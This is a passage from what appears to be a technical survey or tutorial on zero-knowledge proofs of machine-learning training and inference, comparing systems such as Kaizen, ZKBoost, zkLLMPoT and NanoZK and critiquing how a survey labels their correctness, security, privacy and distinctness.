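The left side equals r, so the false claim passes only if r is 0, which is extremely unlikely in a large field. On a GPU, proving one step for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights took less than a second. Kaizen's figures are for a different network and include confirming earlier proofs, so the two times are not directly comparable.

*ZKBoost* proves that a committed model equals the output of a training algorithm on a committed dataset, without repeating the training. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. At every branch, the algorithm picks the question with the highest *gain*, a measure of how much the question improves the predictions. To check a finished model, the circuit sends all the records through the trees and recalculates the gains. If a question about income has a gain of 4.1 at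 some branch and a question about age has a gain of 3.7, the branch must use the income question. The circuit also checks the numbers at the ends of the branches, which determine the predictions.

In ZKBoost, Melissaris and colleagues prove that a model passes these checks if and only if the training algorithm would have produced it. This requires the algorithm to have a fixed rule for ties, because otherwise two different trees could both pass. With such a rule, checking the result is as good as checking the process, except that the company's proof does not show that the company did the training itself. A company that got both the dataset and the finished trees from someone else could make the same proof.

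Namazi and colleagues make a claim about where a model's training data came from. In their example, a doctor asks a language model about the life expectancy of breast cancer patients at a particular hospital, and the answer should come from a model trained on that hospital's records. Their method, ZKPROV, links the response to a model, and the model to a dataset that an authority has approved. It does not prove the training steps, but they say it offers "statistical guarantees" that the model was exposed to that dataset during training.

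Signatures and commitments alone cannot show that a model was trained on an approved dataset, because a company could commit to that dataset and to a model trained on something else. The guarantee therefore depends on the evidence connecting the dataset to the weights. The claim that a model was trained on the dataset (exposure) is also weaker than the claim that it was trained only on that dataset (exclusive use). A model trained on a hospital's records and on unapproved web pages meets the first claim but not the second.

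In *zkLLMPoT*, the company proves the score of its committed weights on texts that an auditor chooses, and claims nothing about the training data. The title calls this a "proof of training", but *zkLLMPoT* contrasts its claim with that of Garg and colleagues, because its own claim leaves out the learning algorithm.

| System | Public | Secret | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Training procedure, commitments to the data and the weights | Data, weights | Gradient descent on the committed data produced the committed weights. |
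| zkDL | Network structure, training settings, commitments | Data, weights and gradients at every step | Every step followed the agreed procedure. |
| ZKBoost | Training settings, commitments to the data and the model | Data, trees | The model equals the algorithm's output on the committed data. |
| ZKPROV | Response, commitments to the data and the weights | Data, weights | The response came from a model linked to an approved dataset. |
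| zkLLMPoT | Architecture, scoring method, texts, commitment to the weights, score | Weights, intermediate values | The committed weights get this score on these texts. |

These claims can't simply be ranked from weak to strong. A company that stole a rival's language model could use zkLLMPoT to prove that the model scores highly, but it could use Kaizen to prove how training produced the weights only if it also had a suitable dataset and a record of the training steps. A company that trained honestly on badly labelled data could use Kaizen to prove how it trained the model, but might not be able to prove a good score.

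Some systems combine the two kinds of claim. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, separates proofs of the training process from proofs about where a model came from or whether it passes an audit. It places ZkAudit in the second group, although a company using ZkAudit first proves that its committed weights came from training on its committed data. Auditors can later ask the company to compute any function of the data and weights and prove the result.

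Two systems can also make the same kind of claim but hide different things. According to *ZKBoost*, an earlier system for decision trees called Sparrow reveals the shape of each tree. ZKBoost pads every tree with dummy branches, so the client cannot tell where the real ones end. Both can be zero-knowledge, because zero-knowledge does not hide what a designer includes in the statement being proved.

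An important reason why researchers choose claims about the finished model is that proving how it was trained can take far longer. Tan and colleagues propose measuring how much a model's error rises when the company repeatedly nudges the model's weights in directions that make it worse. In their experiments, models that withstood the nudges also tended to do better on new data. Proving this measure for VGG-11 took 88.87 minutes. They estimate that proving all 150 passes through the training data would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. The faster proof shows only that the company calculated the measure correctly. Its value to the client depends on how well the measure predicts performance, which has to be tested by experiment.

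### What must the company fix first?

Kaizen lets the company decide during training how many steps to run, which is convenient because developers often stop when a model no longer improves. But after 1,000 steps, the company has 1,000 versions of the model, each with a valid proof, and it can release whichever suits it best. A client worried about this could insist on a fixed number of steps, which is one of the settings the two sides agree on in zkDL.

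In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor first chooses the scoring method and the range of acceptable scores. The company then commits to its weights, and the auditor reveals the texts only after that. Comparing definitions of soundness would not show why this order matters. If the auditor revealed the texts first, the proof of the score would be just as sound, but the score would be much weaker evidence of how the model handles other texts.

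The paper's definition of soundness is also weaker than its main theorem. The definition covers only statements with no witness, but because the system uses Pedersen commitments, a claim of a wrong score may still have a witness. The theorem bounds the probability that the auditor accepts any score other than that of the weights the company committed to, and this bound includes the probability that the company computes a discrete logarithm. The guarantee is therefore closer to knowledge soundness than the definition suggests.

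### Who chooses the random numbers?

Developers use random numbers to set a model's initial weights and shuffle its training data. A computer usually generates all these numbers from one starting number, the *seed*. If the company can choose the seed, it can train many models honestly, pick the one it likes best and prove only that training run. This is called *rejection sampling*. The proof will be valid because the company followed the training procedure.

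In an earlier paper, *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025), Tan, Gascón and colleagues measured how much a company could gain. They trained a reference model with one seed and 1,000 more with other seeds. By choosing among the 1,000 seeds, a company could push up to 13.4% of confident predictions (those with a probability below 0.45 or above 0.55) towards the opposite class.

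For example, suppose a lender wants to reject a particular applicant, and each new seed has an independent 1% chance of producing a model that does so. The chance that at least one of 1,000 seeds works is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

The lender can try many seeds even though proving is slow, because it only has to prove the run it chooses. In the experiment by Garg and colleagues, ordinary training took about one second, while the proof took more than an hour. The lender could train with 1,000 seeds in about 17 minutes.

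Committing to the seed does not prevent this if the lender can try out seeds first, because the commitment only stops it from changing the seed afterwards. Garg and colleagues include the random numbers in the commitment and point out that the verifier could generate them instead. Tan and colleagues list zkDL among the systems in which the verifier helps choose the random numbers. The two sides can also generate the seed together, as in Confidential-DPproof, so that neither controls it. But with many verifiers, the lender would have to train a new model for each one, or the verifiers would all have to trust the same seed.

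A public source of randomness could serve all of them, but the system would depend on that source. The company could instead calculate the seed by hashing its commitment to the data. As with VeriDP, though, it could then try different random numbers in the commitment until it got a seed it liked. Hashing the data directly would prevent this, but the company would then have to prove that it had hashed the same data it committed to, which adds a lot of computation.

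*ZKBoost* avoids this problem by training with an algorithm that uses no random numbers. But if the company can choose the data, it can still search for a model it likes. With data on 10,000 customers, it could train 10,000 slightly different models by leaving out a different customer each time. A deterministic algorithm therefore gives much better protection if the dataset comes from a trusted source.

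The fine-tuning function in ZKPROV includes the learning rate, batches, number of passes and optimiser, but no seed. Since the system does not prove the training steps, it cannot show which random numbers the company used. zkLLMPoT does not restrict them either. A company could try many seeds to get a model with some hidden behaviour, and the auditor would notice only if that behaviour affected the score on the chosen texts. Tan and colleagues describe the seed in Kaizen as an input that the prover knows, and they consider systems of this type open to rejection sampling.

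### Exact claims and error budgets

The equation in *ZKBoost* is exact, but the algorithm it refers to is not standard XGBoost. Standard XGBoost turns a score z into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). ZKBoost uses (z + 2)/4 for scores between −2 and 2, and 0 or 1 outside that range. For a score of 1, the standard probability is about 0.73 and ZKBoost's is 0.75. For a score of 2, they are 0.88 and 1. If a customer who repaid a loan had a score of 2, standard training would keep adjusting the model to raise the score, while ZKBoost would treat the prediction as practically perfect.

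In tests on a few datasets, this and the other changes affected accuracy by at most one percentage point, but the proof does not guarantee that limit. Other papers define correct training similarly. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025), a system for networks that process sequences, proves that the company calculated its gradients correctly "over a quantized finite field".

Tan and colleagues instead make an approximate claim about an exact mathematical object. Their 2025 definition requires the company's weights, w, to lie within a distance ε of the best possible weights, w*. Nobody needs to know w*, because for suitable convex problems

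‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

where ∇L(w) is the gradient of the error at w, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Suppose the error, including the penalty, is (w − 3)²/2 + 0.25w². Then λ = 0.5, the gradient is 1.5w − 3, and the best weight is 2. If the company's weight is 2.1, the gradient is 0.15 and the formula gives a limit of 0.3. The true distance is 0.1, so the guarantee is valid but loose.

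To keep rounding from making the limit too small, the circuit calculates a lower and an upper bound for each number. With two decimal places, for example, it would record 1/3 as between 0.33 and 0.34. Rounding can therefore make the company's result look slightly worse than it is, but never better. The definition also removes the seed from the claim, since w* depends only on the data and the error function. The company can still choose any weights within the limit, but if ε is small, this can change the predictions only slightly. The main drawback is that training most neural networks in the usual way is not a convex problem.

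Akgül and colleagues prove that a company fine-tuned a public language model under a declared programme, using approximations with "explicit error budgets". Such a phrase can describe the difference between the circuit's arithmetic and the original arithmetic, in which case the circuit still allows only one result. It can also mean that the circuit accepts any result close enough to the right one, which lets a dishonest company choose among those results. If each step allowed an error of 0.0001 in a weight, the company could shift that weight by 0.1 over 1,000 steps by making every error in the same direction, though later steps might reduce or increase the effect.

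Akgül and colleagues report that perplexity rose by 2% to 3% in their tests. This is how much the approximations worsen the model's predictions when the company is honest. To know how much a dishonest company could distort the output, a client would need a limit on the worst error that the circuit accepts over the whole run.

The system also offers a public and a private way to select the training examples for each step. Anyone can repeat the public selection, while in the private version the proof hides which examples the company used. This protects the data, but the client then has to rely on the proof to show that the company did not pick the examples to suit itself.

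### Should there be one definition?

A shared definition would make it easier to see what each system proves. Luck and colleagues suggest writing the claim as

f(h, S_train, S_audit) = 1

where h is the committed model, S_train is the committed training data and S_audit is the auditor's test data. The function f returns 1 if the model has the required property. For ZKBoost, f would return 1 if h equals the algorithm's output on S_train. For zkLLMPoT, it would return 1 if the score of h on S_audit is in the acceptable range. This immediately shows that ZKBoost's claim does not depend on the test data, and that zkLLMPoT's does not depend on the training data.

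Such a format could also prevent misunderstandings between researchers. *zkLLMPoT* says that ZkAudit requires an auditor to see or repeat the training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says that it uses zero-knowledge proofs, and the title of ZkAudit's own paper describes audits "without revealing data or models". If all three papers had listed the public and secret values, the contradiction would have been easy to notice.

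But a client needs to know whether the company tried one random seed or 1,000, and the formula does not show this because Luck and colleagues allow S_train to include the random numbers used in training. The formula also does not show whether the auditor revealed the test data before or after the company committed to its model, so Luck and colleagues separately require the property to hold on new data.

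This works well for accuracy and fairness, but not for every use of a proof of training. Garg and colleagues want a company to be able to defend itself against an accusation that it stole a model. A test score can't clear the company, because a stolen copy would get the same score as the original. They also want companies to be able to prove that they trained with differential privacy. Test cases can't show this either, because differential privacy is a property of the training algorithm. For both purposes, the claim has to cover how the company trained the model.

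A single strict definition could also add unnecessary computation to some proofs. Luck and colleagues note that if a model's weights are public, the company can leave out zero-knowledge and the commitments to the weights, which reduces the computation required. A client that supplied its own training data may not need that data hidden from it either.

The most practical solution is probably for papers to share definitions of completeness, knowledge soundness and zero-knowledge, and let each application have its own relation. Each paper would also need to state who chose the data and the seed, and in what order the two sides fixed them. For example, a bank might prove that it produced the model it had committed to by running 1,000 steps of a named algorithm on records signed by its regulator, with a seed that the bank and the regulator generated together. If another bank chose its own seed,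 its proof could be equally sound, but the regulator would know that the bank might have tried many seeds first.

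## How are published schemes classified, and do the labels hold up?

Xing and colleagues label every scheme in their survey with the four properties, using two tables. The first lists 33 schemes for proving ordinary training or inference. The second lists 23 for newer purposes, such as proving that a model is fair or that someone owns it. The total is 56, although at one point they count 22 in the second table and 55 in all. The survey covers schemes made public up to June 2024, and the journal version came out in 2026.

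Such labels let readers compare many schemes quickly, as long as similar schemes get similar labels. Similar schemes mostly do get similar labels for correctness, security and privacy, but often do not for distinctness.

### What the tables count

Xing and colleagues searched Google Scholar and dblp, a database of computer science papers. They excluded general-purpose proof systems, papers with too little analysis or testing, and schemes in which a zero-knowledge proof plays only a small part, such as showing that someone encrypted a value correctly. Applying these rules takes some judgement. FaaS is in the second table, although its proofs show only that an encrypted value is one of several permitted values. Xing and colleagues also include SafetyNets, which is not zero-knowledge, to introduce the subject.

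The division between the tables is also loose. zkLLM is in the second table because Xing and colleagues treat language model inference as a new use. But the first table includes a system by Lu and colleagues that also proves inference for a language model, GPT-2.

The counts below combine the marks in the two tables with the weaknesses that Xing and colleagues describe in their discussion.

| Property | Marked, no weakness described | Marked, weakness described | Doubtful | Not satisfied |
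|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 44 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 32 | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| Privacy | 46 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Distinctness | 10 | 0 | 0 | 46 |

Twelve schemes have weaker correctness. One is ZKROWNN, whose watermark may fail. The other 11 test updates in joint training and may reject an honest update. These tests may also accept a harmful one, so most of these schemes also appear in the security row, along with the five that save time by sampling or approximating. The six doubtful schemes are those in which the prover runs the trusted setup.

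Some schemes provide only limited privacy. In VeriML, zkMLaaS and a scheme by Keuffer and colleagues, the client supplies the main data, so the prover has little to hide. Four other schemes require participants to hand over their local models in readable form. FedZKP, which proves ownership of a jointly trained model, does not keep the model's watermark private.

Only three of the 56 schemes have all four properties with no weakness described: ezDPS, Confidential-PROFITT and the fairness scheme by Tang and colleagues.

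### One label, different weaknesses

A reader can't rank schemes by their security labels, because the labels cover very different problems. zkFL has an empty circle, which means "not satisfied", only because a server could replay old results. In a scheme with a question mark, a prover that kept the trapdoor can forge any result, even though a question mark looks milder than an empty circle.

The labels for update tests also depend on which claim the reader has in mind. A proof can be fully secure for the claim that an update is within a size limit without being secure for the claim that the update is harmless.

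One privacy label seems to follow a different definition from the survey's own. In a scheme by Wu and colleagues, the client owns both the model and the data, splits them into secret shares, and sends these to several servers, which jointly do the computation and prove the result. The servers can't read the client's data unless they pool their shares, and the survey marks the scheme as private. But Xing and colleagues define privacy as protection for the *prover's* data, and their formal definition of even partial privacy requires the prover to have some. The servers here have no data of their own. The scheme provides privacy in the 2010 sense, which protects the client from the worker.

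This would also explain why SafetyNets has no mark. Its client supplies everything too, but the server can read it all. The two labels make sense together only to a reader who knows that "privacy" can refer to either side's data.

### Which schemes count as distinct?

The ten schemes with a mark for distinctness are ezDPS, the three fairness schemes and six of the schemes that test updates. Most of the missing marks are easy to explain. For example, Kaizen proves how a company trained a model and zkLLM proves what a model answered, but neither proof shows how good the model is.

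The difficulty is with schemes that do prove something about quality:

| Scheme | What the proof can show | Marked for distinctness? |
|---|---|---|
| ezDPS | Accuracy is at least a stated value | Yes |
| ZKCMP | Accuracy exceeds a threshold | No |
| zkDT | The fraction of correct predictions | No |
| South and colleagues | Accuracy or another chosen measure | No |
| RoFL | An update passes a size test | Yes |
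| NoV | An update passes a similar test | No |

ZEN and zkCNN belong with the unmarked schemes. Both offer proofs of accuracy, and zkCNN even has the word in its full title.

The survey's formula for distinctness can't explain these differences. It requires a Verify algorithm with at least three possible outputs, and ezDPS only accepts or rejects, so ezDPS should lose its mark. Xing and colleagues' written description is broader and defines distinctness as providing some measure of quality beyond checking that the prover did the computation. By that description ezDPS deserves its mark, but so do zkDT and ZKCMP.

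Separating exact scores from minimum scores doesn't help either, since ezDPS and ZKCMP both prove a minimum. Xing and colleagues' decision to list South and colleagues' method under inference is easier to defend. The label fits the simplest version of the method, in which each proof covers one prediction and readers calculate the accuracy themselves, but not the version in which a final proof reveals only the score.

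The marks for the update tests are no more consistent. Xing and colleagues describe the purpose of all 11 schemes as "local model integrity", and say that considering integrity enriches the criteria for judging results. That reason applies to all 11, yet NoV, VPFL, EIFFeL and two unnamed schemes have no mark. The type of proof system doesn't explain the difference either, because RoFL has a mark and NoV, which uses the same type, does not. A mark is easiest to justify for the scheme by Buyukates and colleagues, which also measures how much each participant contributes.

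Applying the broad description consistently would add at least five accuracy schemes and five update tests, raising the count from 10 to at least 20. Applying the formula would remove every scheme that only accepts or rejects. Either choice would be reasonable, but neither gives the present count of 10, so that count is poor evidence of how many schemes can be used to judge the quality of a result.

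### Other ways to sort schemes

Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting schemes by task: training, testing or inference. By their definition, any proof that a committed model reaches a certain score on a declared test set is a proof of testing, whether the score is exact or a minimum and regardless of what Verify returns. zkDT would count as both inference and testing.

Their three tasks also leave out some schemes. A proof that an update is small fits none of them, because it doesn't show that anyone trained a model properly, tested it or used it to make a prediction. Proofs of ownership don't fit either. Peng and colleagues cover 27 studies from June 2017 to August 2025, fewer than Xing and colleagues found over a shorter period. Peng and colleagues chose representative studies rather than trying to include everything, so the lower count doesn't mean that the field shrank.

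Xing and colleagues also sort schemes by technical route, based on the obstacle their designers tried to overcome. Some designers worked on converting machine learning into circuits, some on making proofs faster, and others on proving additional properties or new kinds of computation. This sorting helps researchers looking for ideas, but a client can learn little from it about what they can rely on. For example, vCNN and VeriML are both in the group for faster proofs, but only vCNN proves the whole computation.

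Sorting schemes by proof system is more useful for estimating the computing resources a scheme needs. According to Peng and colleagues, Modulus Labs compared six proof systems for inference and measured how proving time trades off against memory. The proof system also determines which assumptions a client has to accept and whether someone has to run a trusted setup.

Schemes can also be classified by the stage of a model's life they cover, from data preparation through training, testing and deployment to later changes. ezDPS covers data preparation as well as prediction. Eisenhofer and colleagues cover *machine unlearning*, in which a company removes the influence of certain records from a trained model. Classifying schemes this way helps a regulator see which stages have no proof, and where consecutive proofs must refer to the same commitment.

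A client that hasn't decided to use zero-knowledge proofs first has to choose a kind of evidence. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds for AI agents that use blockchains: cryptographic proofs, attestations from trusted hardware, and "optimistic" approaches, where a result stands unless someone successfully challenges it within a set period.

| Sorted by | Question answered |
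|---|---|
| Property | What can a cheating prover or a curious verifier achieve? |
| Task | Which computation does the proof cover? |
| Technical route | Which obstacle did the designers tackle? |
| Proof system | Which assumptions and how much computation does the proof need? |
| Stage of a model's life | When can someone use the proof? |
| Kind of evidence | Whom or what does the client have to trust? |

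### Labelling NanoZK

NanoZK appeared after the survey's cut-off date, so it is a good test of whether a reader can assign the labels independently. The first step is to write out the statement. For a model with L layers, it has these parts:

- Public: a commitment to the weights, c_W; the input, x; the output, y; and a commitment B to the values passed between each pair of neighbouring layers.
- Secret: the weights, the values inside those commitments and the random numbers used to make them.
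- Relation: the weights open c_W, each layer turns the values in one B into the values in the next, and the first and last steps connect them to x and y.

The statement to be proved is that the committed model outputs y on input x. Wang assumes the model always picks its most likely next token, so each input has one correct output and the statement doesn't cover random sampling.

Next, the reader should check how the layers' proofs are linked. c_W is a *Merkle root*, a single hash that the company computes by hashing pieces of the weights and then repeatedly hashing the results together. It lets each proof show that its layer's weights belong to the committed model. Layer 5's output and layer 6's input must both open the same commitment B, so the company can't swap in different values between the two proofs.

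For correctness, Wang mentions completeness as a standard property of proof systems but gives no separate theorem for NanoZK. A full mark is reasonable for models whose values stay within the circuit's limits. The program stores 1,024 or 2,048 of each lookup table's 65,536 values and interpolates between them, over a fixed range. For the inverse square root in RMSNorm, the range ends at 64. Yoon and colleagues saw inputs of up to about 65,461 to the same function in Qwen2.5-7B, so an honest company running that model might be unable to make a proof.

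For security, Wang considers a company that may swap the model, invent outputs or forge proofs. Like the survey's formula, this covers only efficient adversaries, but the company here has the weights, which the formula does not give its adversary. The main theorem limits the company's chance of success to

(L + 2)(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃)

where ε₁ is the chance of defeating the proof system's knowledge soundness, ε₂ the chance of opening a commitment B in two ways, and ε₃ the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash. If each is 2⁻¹²⁸, a 12-layer model gives about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁷. Wang quotes 3 × 10⁻³⁷, which is the figure for 32 layers, but the difference has no practical importance. NanoZK needs no trusted setup, so it also avoids the survey's question mark. Its guarantee does depend on discrete logarithms being hard to compute.

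The theorem also assumes that each circuit covers its layer's whole computation, which some of the reported figures give reason to doubt. The widest layer that Wang timed has width 2,048. The part in question, the MLP, has two weight matrices with a wider layer of values between them. If that layer is four times as wide, as in Wang's other examples, the matrices contain about 33.6 million weights. The circuit has 2¹⁴, or 16,384, rows, so it would need 2,048 columns to hold each weight once. Proofs in halo2, the framework behind NanoZK, contain at least one 32-byte value per column, so this proof would need at least about 65,000 bytes, but Wang reports 2,016. Either the circuit handles the weights more compactly, or the timed proofs cover only part of the computation. The theorem supports a full mark for the protocol, but a client would need to inspect the circuit before giving the software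 the same mark.

Wang also offers a mode that takes less computation because the auditor checks only some layers. This mode should be labelled partially secure, since a forged layer passes if nobody checks it. Wang suggests prioritizing the layers where changes to the weights affect the output most. If the auditor checks half of GPT-2's layers, this method covers 64.7% of the model's total sensitivity, compared with 54.3% for a random choice. But a company that can predict which layers will be checked could tamper with the others.

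To prevent this, Wang recommends calculating the choice by hashing the commitments B. But the company could then keep changing the random number in one commitment until the choice left out the forged layer, much as VeriML's server could if it picked its own sample. The auditor should instead choose at random after receiving the commitments.

For privacy, Wang describes a simulator in the random oracle model that receives c_W, x and y but neither the weights nor the values between layers. The simulator picks the last commitment B at random, but B must be opened to y for the verifier. This needs only a small fix, since the simulator knows y and can commit to it in the normal way.

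NanoZK would probably get a full mark for privacy under the survey's usual practice, with two qualifications. First, Wang describes c_W as a plain hash of the weights, with no random number, so anyone could hash a public model the same way and check whether the company is using an unmodified copy. Second, the simulator receives x, so the theorem doesn't cover the mode in which an auditor sees only a commitment to the user's input.

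NanoZK gets no mark for distinctness. Wang measured how the lookup tables affect perplexity, but the company doesn't prove that figure, and a valid proof doesn't show whether y is a good answer.

### Labelling Jolt Atlas

*Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) presents another system for proving inference, tested on nanoGPT and GPT-2. The system starts from a model in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and relies heavily on lookup tables. It proves the same general kind of statement as NanoZK, that a certain model gives a certain output on a certain input.

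The security label depends on what "a certain model" means in that statement. An ONNX file normally contains both the architecture and the weights. If a company publishes the whole file, everyone knows which model the proof refers to. If it keeps the weights secret, the verifier needs a binding commitment to them that the company made before the query. Without one, Jolt Atlas would have the same gap as the three-weight model without C, however sound its proof system was. A full mark therefore requires both a commitment in the relation and knowledge soundness for the complete proof.

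The case for a privacy mark is stronger for Jolt Atlas. It uses the sumcheck protocol, which reveals partial totals in its basic form, but Benno and colleagues add a technique called BlindFold, which writes the sumcheck verifier's checks as constraints. The company can then prove that the checks would pass without revealing the messages being checked. As with NanoZK, this protects the weights only if the public values don't reveal them.

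Correctness depends on the tables, which Benno and colleagues compress to save space. If compression changes any of a function's values, the proofs apply to the changed model and not the original ONNX file. Distinctness is simpler to assess, because a proof of inference contains no score. Jolt Atlas would fit the survey's broad description only if someone added a score to the statement being proved, as South and colleagues did with ordinary proofs of inference.
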